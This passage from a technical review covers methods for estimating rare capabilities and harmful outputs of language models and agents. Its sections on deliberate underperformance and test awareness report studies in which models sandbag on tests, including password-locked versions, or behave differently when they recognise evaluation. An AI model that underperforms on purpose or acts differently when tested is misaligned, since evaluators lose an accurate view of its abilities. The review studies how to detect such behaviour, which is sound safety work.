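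Yang and colleagues built proposals by adjusting the language model's own weights. In their most easily verified tests, on events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate from a small model, GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^-7 were on average within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value (a factor of about 16), which is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion. Their largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work for the long traces of a frontier model.

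Ordinary decoding settings also create a proposal distribution. *HyPER* (2026), a method for combining several reasoning paths, treats temperature, top-p sampling and path pruning as creating one. An evaluator who samples traces at a temperature of 0.6 estimates the success rate under those settings, and would need to reweight the traces to estimate the rate at a temperature of 1. Reweighting cannot account for traces that top-p sampling excludes, because they never appear in the sample.

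### Whether the probability tracks correctness

Most of the evidence about this measurement comes from model training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The reward for a reasoning task is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, which requires a program that can recognise correct answers. Since 2025, several groups have instead based the reward on the probability the model assigns to a reference answer after its reasoning.

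Zhou and colleagues' VeriFree method uses the probability of the whole reference answer as the reward. During training of a model with 8 billion parameters, the average of this probability correlated at 0.82 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. This correlation comes from a single training run that directly pushed the probability up while accuracy was also rising, so it is weak evidence of whether the probability is right for any one question.

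Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, tested how well different scoring methods separate correct individual responses from incorrect ones. They sampled eight responses per question, had people judge each one, and from each of two datasets kept 50 questions with both correct and incorrect responses. They then measured each method's AUC, the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A rule-based checker reached 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, where it rejected many correct answers because of their wording. A model trained to check answers reached 0.92 and 0.69. Scoring by the reference answer's probability gave an AUC at least 2% higher than the trained checker's on mathematics and 20% higher on general questions, even when the probability came from a model with only half a billion parameters.

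This is good evidence that the score can separate good reasoning from bad. But Yu and colleagues kept only questions with both kinds of response, so they left out the questions the model almost always fails, which matter most for detecting a weak ability.

Their score is also not a success rate, because it averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. Yu and colleagues give the example of a three-token answer whose probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55, but the product rises from 0.0063 to 0.0315, so the model would write the answer five times as often after the second trace. The product is the right score for measuring a success rate, but Yu and colleagues prefer the average for training because a synonym in the reference answer can sharply lower the product. When they trained with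 a score based on the product, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems, was 33.5% instead of 55.4%.

Yu and colleagues also subtract the score the reference answer gets without reasoning. Evaluators could use the same comparison to measure how much an ability depends on the reasoning trace.

Averages of log-probabilities can rank models in the wrong order. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same Qwen model in two ways and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems:

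| Training reward | Correct sampled answers | Average log-probability per answer token (32 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference answer | 53.3% | −1.03 |
| Log-probability of the reference answer | 44.2% | −0.39 |

The model with the much better average log-probability answered correctly less often. With greedy decoding, the two models were almost level, at 56.5% and 56.8%. The least probable answers dominate an average of logarithms, as they do in the totals that Hangya and colleagues used. Training on log-probabilities therefore leads a model to leave some probability on every plausible answer.

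Training with the log-probability as the reward works about as well as training with right-or-wrong rewards. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) compared the two on the same training data. Average accuracy on seven mathematics and science tests was 31.5% with either reward. On four general tests, it was 36.4% with the log-probability and 34.6% with right-or-wrong rewards. However, these results do not show that the probabilities accurately estimate success rates, because training mainly needs the reward to rank different traces for the same question correctly.

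Long reference answers are more difficult to use because their exact probabilities can become vanishingly small, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw this when they trained models on mathematical proofs. Rewarding the probability of the reference proof brought almost no improvement. Rewarding its log-probability raised the proof's probability, but a Llama model's reasoning traces shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and the result was no better than training on the proofs without any reasoning. Even before training, longer traces tended to be followed by lower log-probabilities. A low score for a proof or an essay after a long trace may therefore reflect the many other ways to write a correct answer, and would be weak evidence that the model cannot produce one.

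### Scoring a complete agent solution

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, write code or browse the web, and feeds the results back to it. Tests of dangerous abilities often use agents because tasks such as breaking into a network take many steps. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed several ways to estimate an agent's success rate when every full attempt at a task fails. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues examined two of these methods, one using milestones and the other expert help.

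The golden-solution method depends more directly on log-probabilities than any other proposal. A person writes a complete solution, including the reasoning and every command. The evaluator feeds it to the model and multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens the agent would have to write, each given everything before it. The evaluator leaves out the probabilities of the instructions and command output, which serve only as context.

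The product is a lower bound on the success rate, provided that the computer responds to the commands as it did when the person wrote the solution. For long solutions the bound is practically useless. With 500 tokens at a probability of 0.8 each, it is

0.8^500 ≈ 3.5 × 10^-49

An agent that is very good at a task can still assign the golden solution a very low probability. Suppose an agent always succeeds, but at 161 points in its work it chooses at random between two equally good wordings. It then has 2^161 different solutions, each with a probability of about 3.4 × 10^-49. An agent that almost always fails could assign the golden solution the same probability.

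Human-written text lowers the product of the token probabilities further if its style differs from the model's own. The method is most informative for short actions with few alternatives. For example, a five-token command with a probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of 0.33. For longer solutions, the total log-probability may still be useful for comparing models of different sizes, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed.

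### Splitting a task into milestones

The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must pass in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each step, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it passes. The estimated success rate is the product:

success rate = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 passed) × … × P(step n | earlier steps passed)

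If an agent passes each step of a two-step task once in 20 attempts on average, its success rate on the whole task is 1/400, and 100 full attempts have a 78% chance of including no success. About 95 of them will fail at the first step and provide no data on the second. With roughly the same amount of computation, the evaluator can try each step 100 times, since each is only part of the task. The chance of seeing no success on at least one step is then 1.2%. Multiplying the two measured pass rates gives an estimate of the whole task's success rate. Its variance is about 9.5 times lower than that of the estimate from full attempts, and its standard deviation is 0.0016 instead of 0.0050.

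Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that involved running code, using a terminal and solving puzzles. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 made 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. When a full attempt counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates were good, and only one task's true rate fell outside its 97.5% confidence interval. When only the final output mattered, as it usually would in practice, the method consistently underestimated the true rate, which fell outside the interval in seven of the ten tasks.

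The table shows the results for five of the tasks. The last column refers to the expert method described further below.

| Task | All milestones passed in order | Final output correct | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing and running a script | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Debugging a program | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Following clues through folders | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
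| Calculating a volume of freon | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.004 |

The estimates are too low because agents can bypass the milestones by completing steps in another order, guessing the result of a step, or using an approach that nobody foresaw. In one mathematics problem, the evaluators expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. These tasks were unusually sequential, so the error would probably be larger for tasks like debugging a large program, where an agent can fix the faults in almost any order. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet suits the method better, because it is hard to generate an address without first downloading the software and creating the wallet.

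The estimate also depends on the state from which each step starts. In the script task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. The estimate was 0.1% when the second step started from those solutions and 4.3% when it started from a human-written one. In full attempts, the agent passed both milestones 1% of the time and produced the correct final output 3% of the time. When the ability is weak, estimates can therefore be too low or too high by a large factor.

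### When every milestone attempt fails

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "clean sheet" for a result in which the agent fails every attempt at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported one for "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. Two Gemini models each made ten unaided attempts at every milestone and failed them all. From such a record, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in one complete trial, but an agent in use may try many times.

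Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts the agent could make before they can no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The answer depends mostly on whether a failure destroys the progress made so far.

| Effect of a failure | Attempts covered by the evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent starts again from the first milestone | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof |
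| The agent keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

If every milestone had a success rate of 8.8%, forty failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time, so forty failures cannot rule out a rate that high. At this rate, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is 0.088^4, or about 6 × 10^-5. An agent that must start again after each failure needs such a run. The run could start at any of B − 3 places in B attempts, so the agent's chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 6 × 10^-5. This upper bound first exceeds 1% at 170 attempts. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing passes 1% at the eleventh attempt.

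Evaluators need to know whether an agent can save its work before they draw conclusions from tests with no successes. If the agent can pick up where it left off, forty failures cover only ten attempts.

Even these figures require strong assumptions. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and its chance of passing a milestone in real use must never exceed its chance in the test, regardless of what happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a hidden common cause would break the second condition. Suppose that in one campaign out of 100 the agent finds an idea that lets it pass every milestone, and that otherwise it always fails. Each milestone tested separately has a 1% success rate, and multiplying the rates for four milestones gives 10^-8. The true rate of passing all four is 1%, a million times higher. Forty separate test attempts would all fail 67% of the time.

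### Expert choices and weighted ensembles

If an agent cannot pass a milestone, evaluators can measure how much help it needs. In the expert best-of-N method, the model writes N possible next actions at each step. The evaluator sorts them by their probability under the model, and a human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i on the list, the method assigns that step a probability of

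1 / [i × (i + 1)]

If the expert picks the i-th action on the list, that step gets a probability of 1/[i × (i + 1)], which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These values sum to 1 over an endless list, so they form a valid probability distribution. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the probabilities at each step. The expert's help at each step is log₂[i × (i + 1)] bits, so even picking the first action counts as one bit.

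Højmark and colleagues point out that this is importance sampling with the wrong weight. The expert's choices act as the proposal, so the correct weight would be the model's probability of taking an action divided by the expert-guided process's probability of taking it. If nearly every action would make progress, the weight should be close to 1. The formula never gives more than 1/2, so ten trivial steps reduce the estimate to at most 1/1,024. In the doubling task, the agent succeeded 96% of the time but the method estimated 0.4%, which is what eight steps at 1/2 each would give. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the true success rates.

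Rescaling the results would not help. An evaluator could add trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, to an easy task until its total in bits matched that of a hard task. The two tasks would then have the same score but very different success rates.

In an alternative called the expert completion ratio, the expert counts how many of the N actions make progress and continues from the best one. If three of ten do, the step gets a probability of roughly 0.3. This method gave 0.98 for the doubling task, close to the true rate, but 0.24 for the freon task, where the agent produced the correct output 91% of the time. The method assumes that an agent never recovers from an action the expert rejects, but stronger agents often correct their own mistakes. It also depends on the expert's judgment and takes a lot of the expert's time.

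Højmark and colleagues recommended looking to other fields that estimate rare events, and suggested weighted ensemble sampling, a technique from molecular simulation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since adapted it to text generation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method runs many partial outputs in parallel, and at regular checkpoints it copies the promising ones and drops some of the others. It weights each output so that the final estimate stays correct.

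Suppose there are 100 partial outputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look promising at a checkpoint. The method separates the promising outputs from the rest and continues with 50 from each group. The 50 in the promising group share its total weight of 0.02, so each gets 0.0004. The other 50 share 0.98, so each gets 0.0196. Each output from the promising group that ends in the rare event adds 0.0004 to the estimate.

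The original model generates all the text, so the estimate doesn't involve products of token ratios. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the outputs, although a poor grouping can leave the variance high. Unlike milestones, the groups are used only to choose where to direct effort, so an output that succeeds in an unexpected way still counts. Liu and colleagues group outputs partly by the model's internal activations, which requires white-box access. They tested the method on generated text, such as toxic stories. Using it for agents would also require copying the state of the agent's computer at every checkpoint.

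## Telling a weak ability from a lucky guess or a suppressed answer

Suppose forced scoring gives a correct answer a probability of 10^-4. If the answer is a four-digit code, a model that assigned equal probability to all 10,000 possible codes would get the same score. If the answer is a working program of 200 tokens, blind guessing cannot explain the score, although memorization might. If the developer trained the model to refuse such requests, the model may be far more capable than the score suggests. To interpret the score, an evaluator has to compare it with other scores.

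### High scores without the ability

Some answers, such as small round numbers, "yes" and the names of famous people, are probable after almost any question, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. A correct answer can also score well because few answers are plausible. If the question is what year a nineteenth-century painter died, a model that has learned only the century will give each year a probability of about 1%. A probability of 10^-4 on the correct year would then be a hundred times lower than a guess would give it.

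The prompt can also reveal the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked the open model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. The model gave "Volvo" a probability of 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The researchers suggest that the model wrote "Volvo" only because the word was in the question.

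Memorization is harder to rule out. For a factual question, having memorized the fact is the ability. But if a published mathematics or programming problem and its solution were in the training data, a model could give the solution a high probability without being able to solve a similar problem. Forced scoring is especially vulnerable because the reference solution is often the same text that was published with the test. One warning sign is a solution that scores far higher in its published wording than in an equally natural paraphrase. Questions written after the developer collected the training data are a better safeguard.

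### Matched wrong answers and altered questions

Suppose the question is who composed an obscure opera, and the correct surname has a probability of 10^-4. The evaluator also scores matched wrong answers, here composers from the same country and period whose surnames are about as long and as common. The comparison is a log-ratio:

log-ratio = ln P(right answer | question) − ln P(wrong answer | question)

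If the right name has a probability of 10^-4 and a typical matched wrong name has a probability of 10^-6, the log-ratio is ln 100, or about 4.6. The model would write the right name a hundred times as often as a comparable wrong one, which suggests that it has weak knowledge of the opera. If the wrong names also have a probability of 10^-4, the log-ratio is 0, and the right name is one of many guesses. Sampled answers would have the same success rate in both cases.

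One wrong name is too few for comparison, since a model with no knowledge would still rank the right name higher about half the time. With 19 matched wrong names, the right one would come first by luck only once in 20. Evaluators can also combine many questions. If each of 100 questions has one matched wrong answer, a model with no knowledge should rank the right answer higher about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 would be hard to explain as luck.

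To detect a weak ability, the evaluator should choose the wrong answers for comparison without looking at the model's output. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, and they take the wrong answers from the model's own samples because randomly chosen ones are often too easy to reject. That test is too strict for a weak ability. Any wrong answer that appears in 1,000 samples probably has a probability of around 10^-3 or more, so a right answer at 10^-4 would score lower even if the model gave it a higher probability than thousands of other names.

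The right composer's name may also get a higher probability just because the composer is more famous than the others. The mutual-information score, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Surface Form Competition*, corrects for this. If a prompt that leaves out the opera's title already gives the two names probabilities of 10^-4 and 10^-6, the title contributed nothing to the log-ratio of 4.6, which only measures fame.

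Removing the question changes the format of the prompt, which can distort the scores. An alternative is to change the question so that a former wrong answer becomes the right one. Here the evaluator asks about an opera by composer A and another by composer B, and scores both names each time:

| Question | P("A") | P("B") | Log-ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who composed the opera by A? | 10^-4 | 10^-6 | 4.6 |
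| Who composed the opera by B? | 2 × 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-6 | 1.4 |

The model prefers A both times, so a simple ranking would count one question right and one wrong. But changing the opera moves the log-ratio by 3.2 in the right direction, a 25-fold change in the odds. A's fame, the length of the names and how the tokenizer splits them affect both rows alike, so they largely cancel out.

Altered questions also expose memorized answers. If a test includes 17 × 24, which is 408, the evaluator can change it to 17 × 25, which is 425. A model that still gives 408 a higher probability than 425 has probably memorized the answer rather than learned to multiply. The evaluator can also run the test on a much smaller model. If the smaller model shows the same log-ratio on a task well beyond its ability, the wording of the question or the answers probably contains a clue.

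### Low scores despite the ability

Refusal training can greatly lower an answer's probability without removing the knowledge behind it. Suppose a model opens 99.99% of its replies to a question with a refusal and gives the right answer in 30% of the rest. Forced scoring gives the right answer a probability of 10^-4 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^-5. In natural logarithms, the non-refusing opening contributes −9.2 and the answer itself only −1.2, so the token-by-token scores show that most of the probability was lost at the opening. A model that didn't know the answer would lose it at the tokens that carry the information.

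*Unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, can leave a similar pattern. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises tests of unlearning for relying on greedy decoding. In its example, the first token of a sensitive answer was improbable, but once it had been sampled, the model assigned much higher probabilities to the tokens that followed. This pattern doesn't prove hidden knowledge, because the first token of any answer can make the rest predictable, as "New" does for "York". The evaluator should compare the probabilities of the later tokens with those in a wrong answer that starts the same way.

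Comparing the released model with a version that has had no refusal training is a more direct test for suppression. If the version without refusal training gives the answer a probability of 0.3 and the released model gives it 3 × 10^-5, refusal training is the likely cause of the gap. But the two versions may also differ in how well they handle the chat format, so the evaluator should score both on some harmless questions of similar difficulty and check that the scores are close.

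Easy questions serve the same purpose when the format is unfamiliar. If the model gives very low probabilities to answers it certainly knows, the format is lowering the scores, and low scores on the hard questions are not evidence that it lacks the ability.

Some knowledge stays inside a model even though nobody tried to suppress it. Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. For the bus question, the methods disagreed sharply:

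| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | near 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

The model may have preferred BMW because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Across the study, the probe ranked on average 40% more pairs correctly than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although none of the 1,000 samples contained it.

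In every comparison, asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better than scoring the answer itself. An evaluator can therefore recover some of this knowledge without access to activations.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) traced how correct answers were suppressed across the layers of Qwen and Llama models that were counting letters in words. Probes could read the correct count from the models' activations, but the later layers increasingly favoured a wrong answer. The last layer's feed-forward block removed about 7.5% of the probability on the correct count.

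### Changes in the output layer during training

During training, a model may also encode an answer before it can express it. A language model's output layer, or unembedding matrix, converts the final hidden state, a list of numbers computed from the text so far, into logits. The layer has one row of numbers for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row and the hidden state. Training changes both the hidden state and the output layer, so an improvement in either can make an answer more probable.

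Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1), and subtracting the row for "is" from the row for "are" gives (−1, 1) early in training and (1, −1) at the end. With the early rows, the dot product is −1, which makes "is" about 2.7 times as probable as "are". With the final rows, the dot product is +1, so the same hidden state makes "are" about 2.7 times as probable as "is".

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal in Pythia-1B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout training. After 1,000 training steps, the model gave "is" a higher probability than "are" as the continuation of "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers passed the same hidden state through the output layer from the end of training, "are" became more likely. On a set of similar sentences, this swap raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. But accuracy fell to 56.6% when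 they first rotated the final output layer to match the early one as closely as possible, so the swap alone is weak evidence that the early output layer was limiting the model's accuracy.

Probes trained by He and colleagues give stronger evidence. By step 512 in the larger Pythia-6.9B, a probe could predict almost perfectly from the hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural. The model's output layer was still at chance, as was every output layer they tried from other intermediate stages. Probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, so the words alone did not reveal the answer. They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. The faster it learned, the smaller the early gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed.

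In the Pythia models, the output layer reorganized between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, and the lag mostly disappeared soon afterwards, so it is unlikely to explain a low score in a finished model. But the lag could mislead someone who uses very early versions to predict when an ability will appear, because the answer's probability may start to rise well after the model has learned the relevant distinction. These results concern choices between two words, and a probe's success on such a choice is weak evidence of when a model could carry out a longer task.

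### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability on a test. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave the open model Kimi K2.6 data-analysis questions. The model never sandbagged when it saw only the questions. With an added note that high scores would count as a sign of dangerous capabilities, it sandbagged on 43% of the questions. After further training on documents that taught it the test was real and would have consequences, it sandbagged on 96%.

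Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss use multiple-choice tests, because someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers in order to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the same test to three small models, using ten-option questions from four subjects. When told to underperform, no model scored significantly below chance in any subject. When told to pick the least likely answer, two of the three scored significantly below chance, with accuracy as low as 2.4%. These two could identify the right answers well enough to avoid them, but largely didn't follow the instruction to underperform.

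The third model, Llama 3 8B, followed that instruction by favouring certain letters. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli reordered the options and found that the model chose E about half the time, regardless of which answer was there. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when it answered honestly. The probability of the correct letter would be nearly meaningless here unless the evaluator averaged it over all positions.

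Stronger forms of hiding can show clearly in the probabilities. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) studied six versions of small models that were either instructed to underperform or trained to do so unless a password was present. It took the letter with the highest logit as each model's answer. On four-option science questions, the six averaged 5% correct, compared with 92% for the honest versions and 25% for guessing. On 100 questions, a score of 5 is more than four standard deviations below chance. The right answers had unusually low probabilities, so strongly negative log-ratios against matched wrong answers can reveal knowledge just as positive ones can.

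This works only if the model overdoes it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team of researchers prepare five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team try to identify those two. At first, the second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. It classified two correctly after it was allowed to train the models.

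The sandbagging models were harder to catch when they imitated a real weaker model, especially when they were trained to match its probabilities and not just its chosen tokens. If the match is exact, forced scoring on the test gives the same scores as the weaker model, so comparing right and wrong answers won't reveal the hidden ability. Training to reduce refusals did not expose it either, so a version without refusal training is not a safe control for sandbagging. Evaluators with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model. In the contest, training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but such training sometimes improved the honest models too.

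Earlier results from the same model can also help reveal suppressed answers, even when the current answers look natural. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared models' scores on 40 questions with past estimates of their ability. This comparison flagged 84% of the runs in which a model was told to do worse on everything. A check for unusual patterns of right and wrong answers within a run flagged only 35%, though it was better at catching underperformance limited to certain topics. The evaluator needs a past result from when the model was trying, which may not exist for a new model.

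### Log-probabilities as a sign of test awareness

Since a model may sandbag only when it recognises a test, evaluators also look for signs that it has done so. Reasoning models sometimes write that they are probably being tested, but a model that writes nothing of the kind may still have recognised the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (optional labels in Python programs) more often in situations that looked like tests. They then resampled parts of one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. The model still used type hints 7.0% more often in test-like situations, and in a second model the difference was 65.3%.

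A 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3 32B used forced scoring to look for unexpressed awareness of being tested. At the end of each sentence in a reasoning trace, the researchers scored "The user might be testing" as the next sentence. They took the highest value in the trace as the prompt's score, then checked how well it distinguished safety-test prompts from real user conversations.

For Kimi K2.5, the method reached an AUC of 0.79 with one trace per prompt, while counting how often the model mentioned testing reached only 0.75 with 100 traces. Whether a trace mentioned testing explained just 0.4% of the variance in the method's score. The method reached an AUC of 0.74 even before the model had written anything.

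Safety tests differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, so a score that separates the two does not prove that the model recognised a test. A second result avoids this problem by comparing prompts within the safety test. The probability at the start of the reasoning predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention testing in at least one of 100 traces, with an AUC of 0.77. Across prompts, the score correlated at 0.59 with the probability of "This is clearly a test" but at only 0.08 with that of "This is a fictional scenario", so it does not simply measure how strange the prompt seems.

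The method depends on the model's tendency to remark on signs of a test in phrases like these, so it might miss a model trained never to do so. A high score is also not evidence of sandbagging, since a model can recognise a test and still answer as accurately as it can. But if a correct answer has a low probability on prompts with a high awareness score, the evaluator has reason to make the prompts look less like a test and score the answer again.

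### Whether one in a million counts as a capability

Even after these checks, people can disagree about whether a success rate of 10^-6 counts as a capability. One argument against is that softmax gives every text some probability, so without a minimum rate every model would be capable of everything. A rate of 10^-6 on a six-digit code is also no better than trying the codes in order, which needs no model. If a medical model gave the right diagnosis once in a million attempts and a confident wrong one otherwise, doctors would not say it could diagnose the disease.

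However, a probability of 10^-6 can be far above chance. A model picking 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular answer with a probability of about 10^-94. A model that reaches 10^-6 has learned nearly everything needed to write that answer, and an attacker who can check results automatically may be able to make a million attempts. Reinforcement learning can also build on rare successes, but there is nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

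Under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, a model can know a fact that it practically never writes, as long as some way of scoring its answers ranks the right one first. This is a reasonable definition of knowledge, but it would be a poor definition of a dangerous capability, because the harm depends on what someone can get the model to produce.

For a safety decision, it is useful to compare the model with the easiest alternative. Suppose a model succeeds about once in a million attempts both at guessing a six-digit code and at writing a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. An attacker could find the code just as well with a simple counting program, but random guessing would never produce the exploit. The model could therefore help an attacker get a working exploit, provided that a test can pick it out from the failed attempts. It makes sense to call only the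 exploit writing a capability, and to state how many attempts it takes.

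## Forecasting rare outputs across many prompts

If a model produces a harmful output in one of every million conversations on average, every prompt may have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting it, or one prompt in a million may elicit it every time while the others never do. With one reply per prompt, the average number of harmful outputs is the same, but in the second case anyone who finds a bad prompt can get the output whenever they want.

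Real models show both kinds of rarity. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open chat models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. Another model also reworded each request in 25 ways, and for one request to Phi-4 the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3. A measurement on one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when many people ask the same thing in their own words.

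### Elicitation probability and three measures of risk

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to use at most 1,000 prompts to predict what a model will do on tens of thousands. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Two prompts that have produced only refusals may have elicitation probabilities of 10^-3 and 10^-9, and the forecast uses that difference.

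For n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they define three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest of the n probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, τ.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose one of 10,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.3 and the others each have 10^-5. The worst-query risk is 0.3, the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.1 is one in 10,000, and the aggregate risk is 37%. Without the 0.3 prompt, the aggregate risk would still be 9.5%, even though no single prompt would be useful to an attacker.

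All three measures depend on the upper end of the distribution, so Jones and colleagues forecast one function, Qₚ(n), the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Its value at n is the forecast of the worst-query risk. To forecast the behaviour frequency, they find the n at which Qₚ(n) equals the threshold and take 1/n. For the aggregate risk, they draw n probabilities at random, using measured values for ordinary prompts and forecast values for rarer ones, and apply the formula above.

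### The Gumbel-tail method

The method starts by converting each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. One prompt in n exceeds the score Q(n), so S = 1/n at that point and −log n = aQ(n) + b. Solving for the score gives

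Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Equation 5 of the paper has a sign error and prints log n − b instead. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which tested the method independently, gives the correct form. To turn the score back into a probability, the evaluator computes Qₚ(n) = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Substituting the formula for Q(n) shows that −log Qₚ(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), so every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log Qₚ(n) by the same factor.

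Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. Between these two points, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. The forecast takes off another third at each further step:

| Rarity of the prompt | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.82 | −2.63 | 10^-6 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 10^-4 |
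| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.0022 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.73 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

In this example, a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. The forecast for the one-in-100,000 prompt is 0.017, but with the misprinted sign it would be above 0.99. The same line predicts that about one prompt in 2.6 million has a probability above 0.1 of producing the behaviour.

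The evaluator fits the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, assuming that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all prompts score above the i-th highest of m scores. Schwarzer and Niekum inferred this convention from the published plot. With 1,000 prompts, the ten points cover fractions from about one in 100 to one in 1,000, or one order of magnitude. A forecast for 90,000 prompts extends the line by almost two more orders of magnitude.

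The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. One is the Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of S is very nearly linear for high values. Jones and colleagues' only argument that the scores should belong to this family is an analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the computation used. They suggest that trying more prompts is a similar kind of optimization. This argument is weak, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

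### Accuracy of the forecasts

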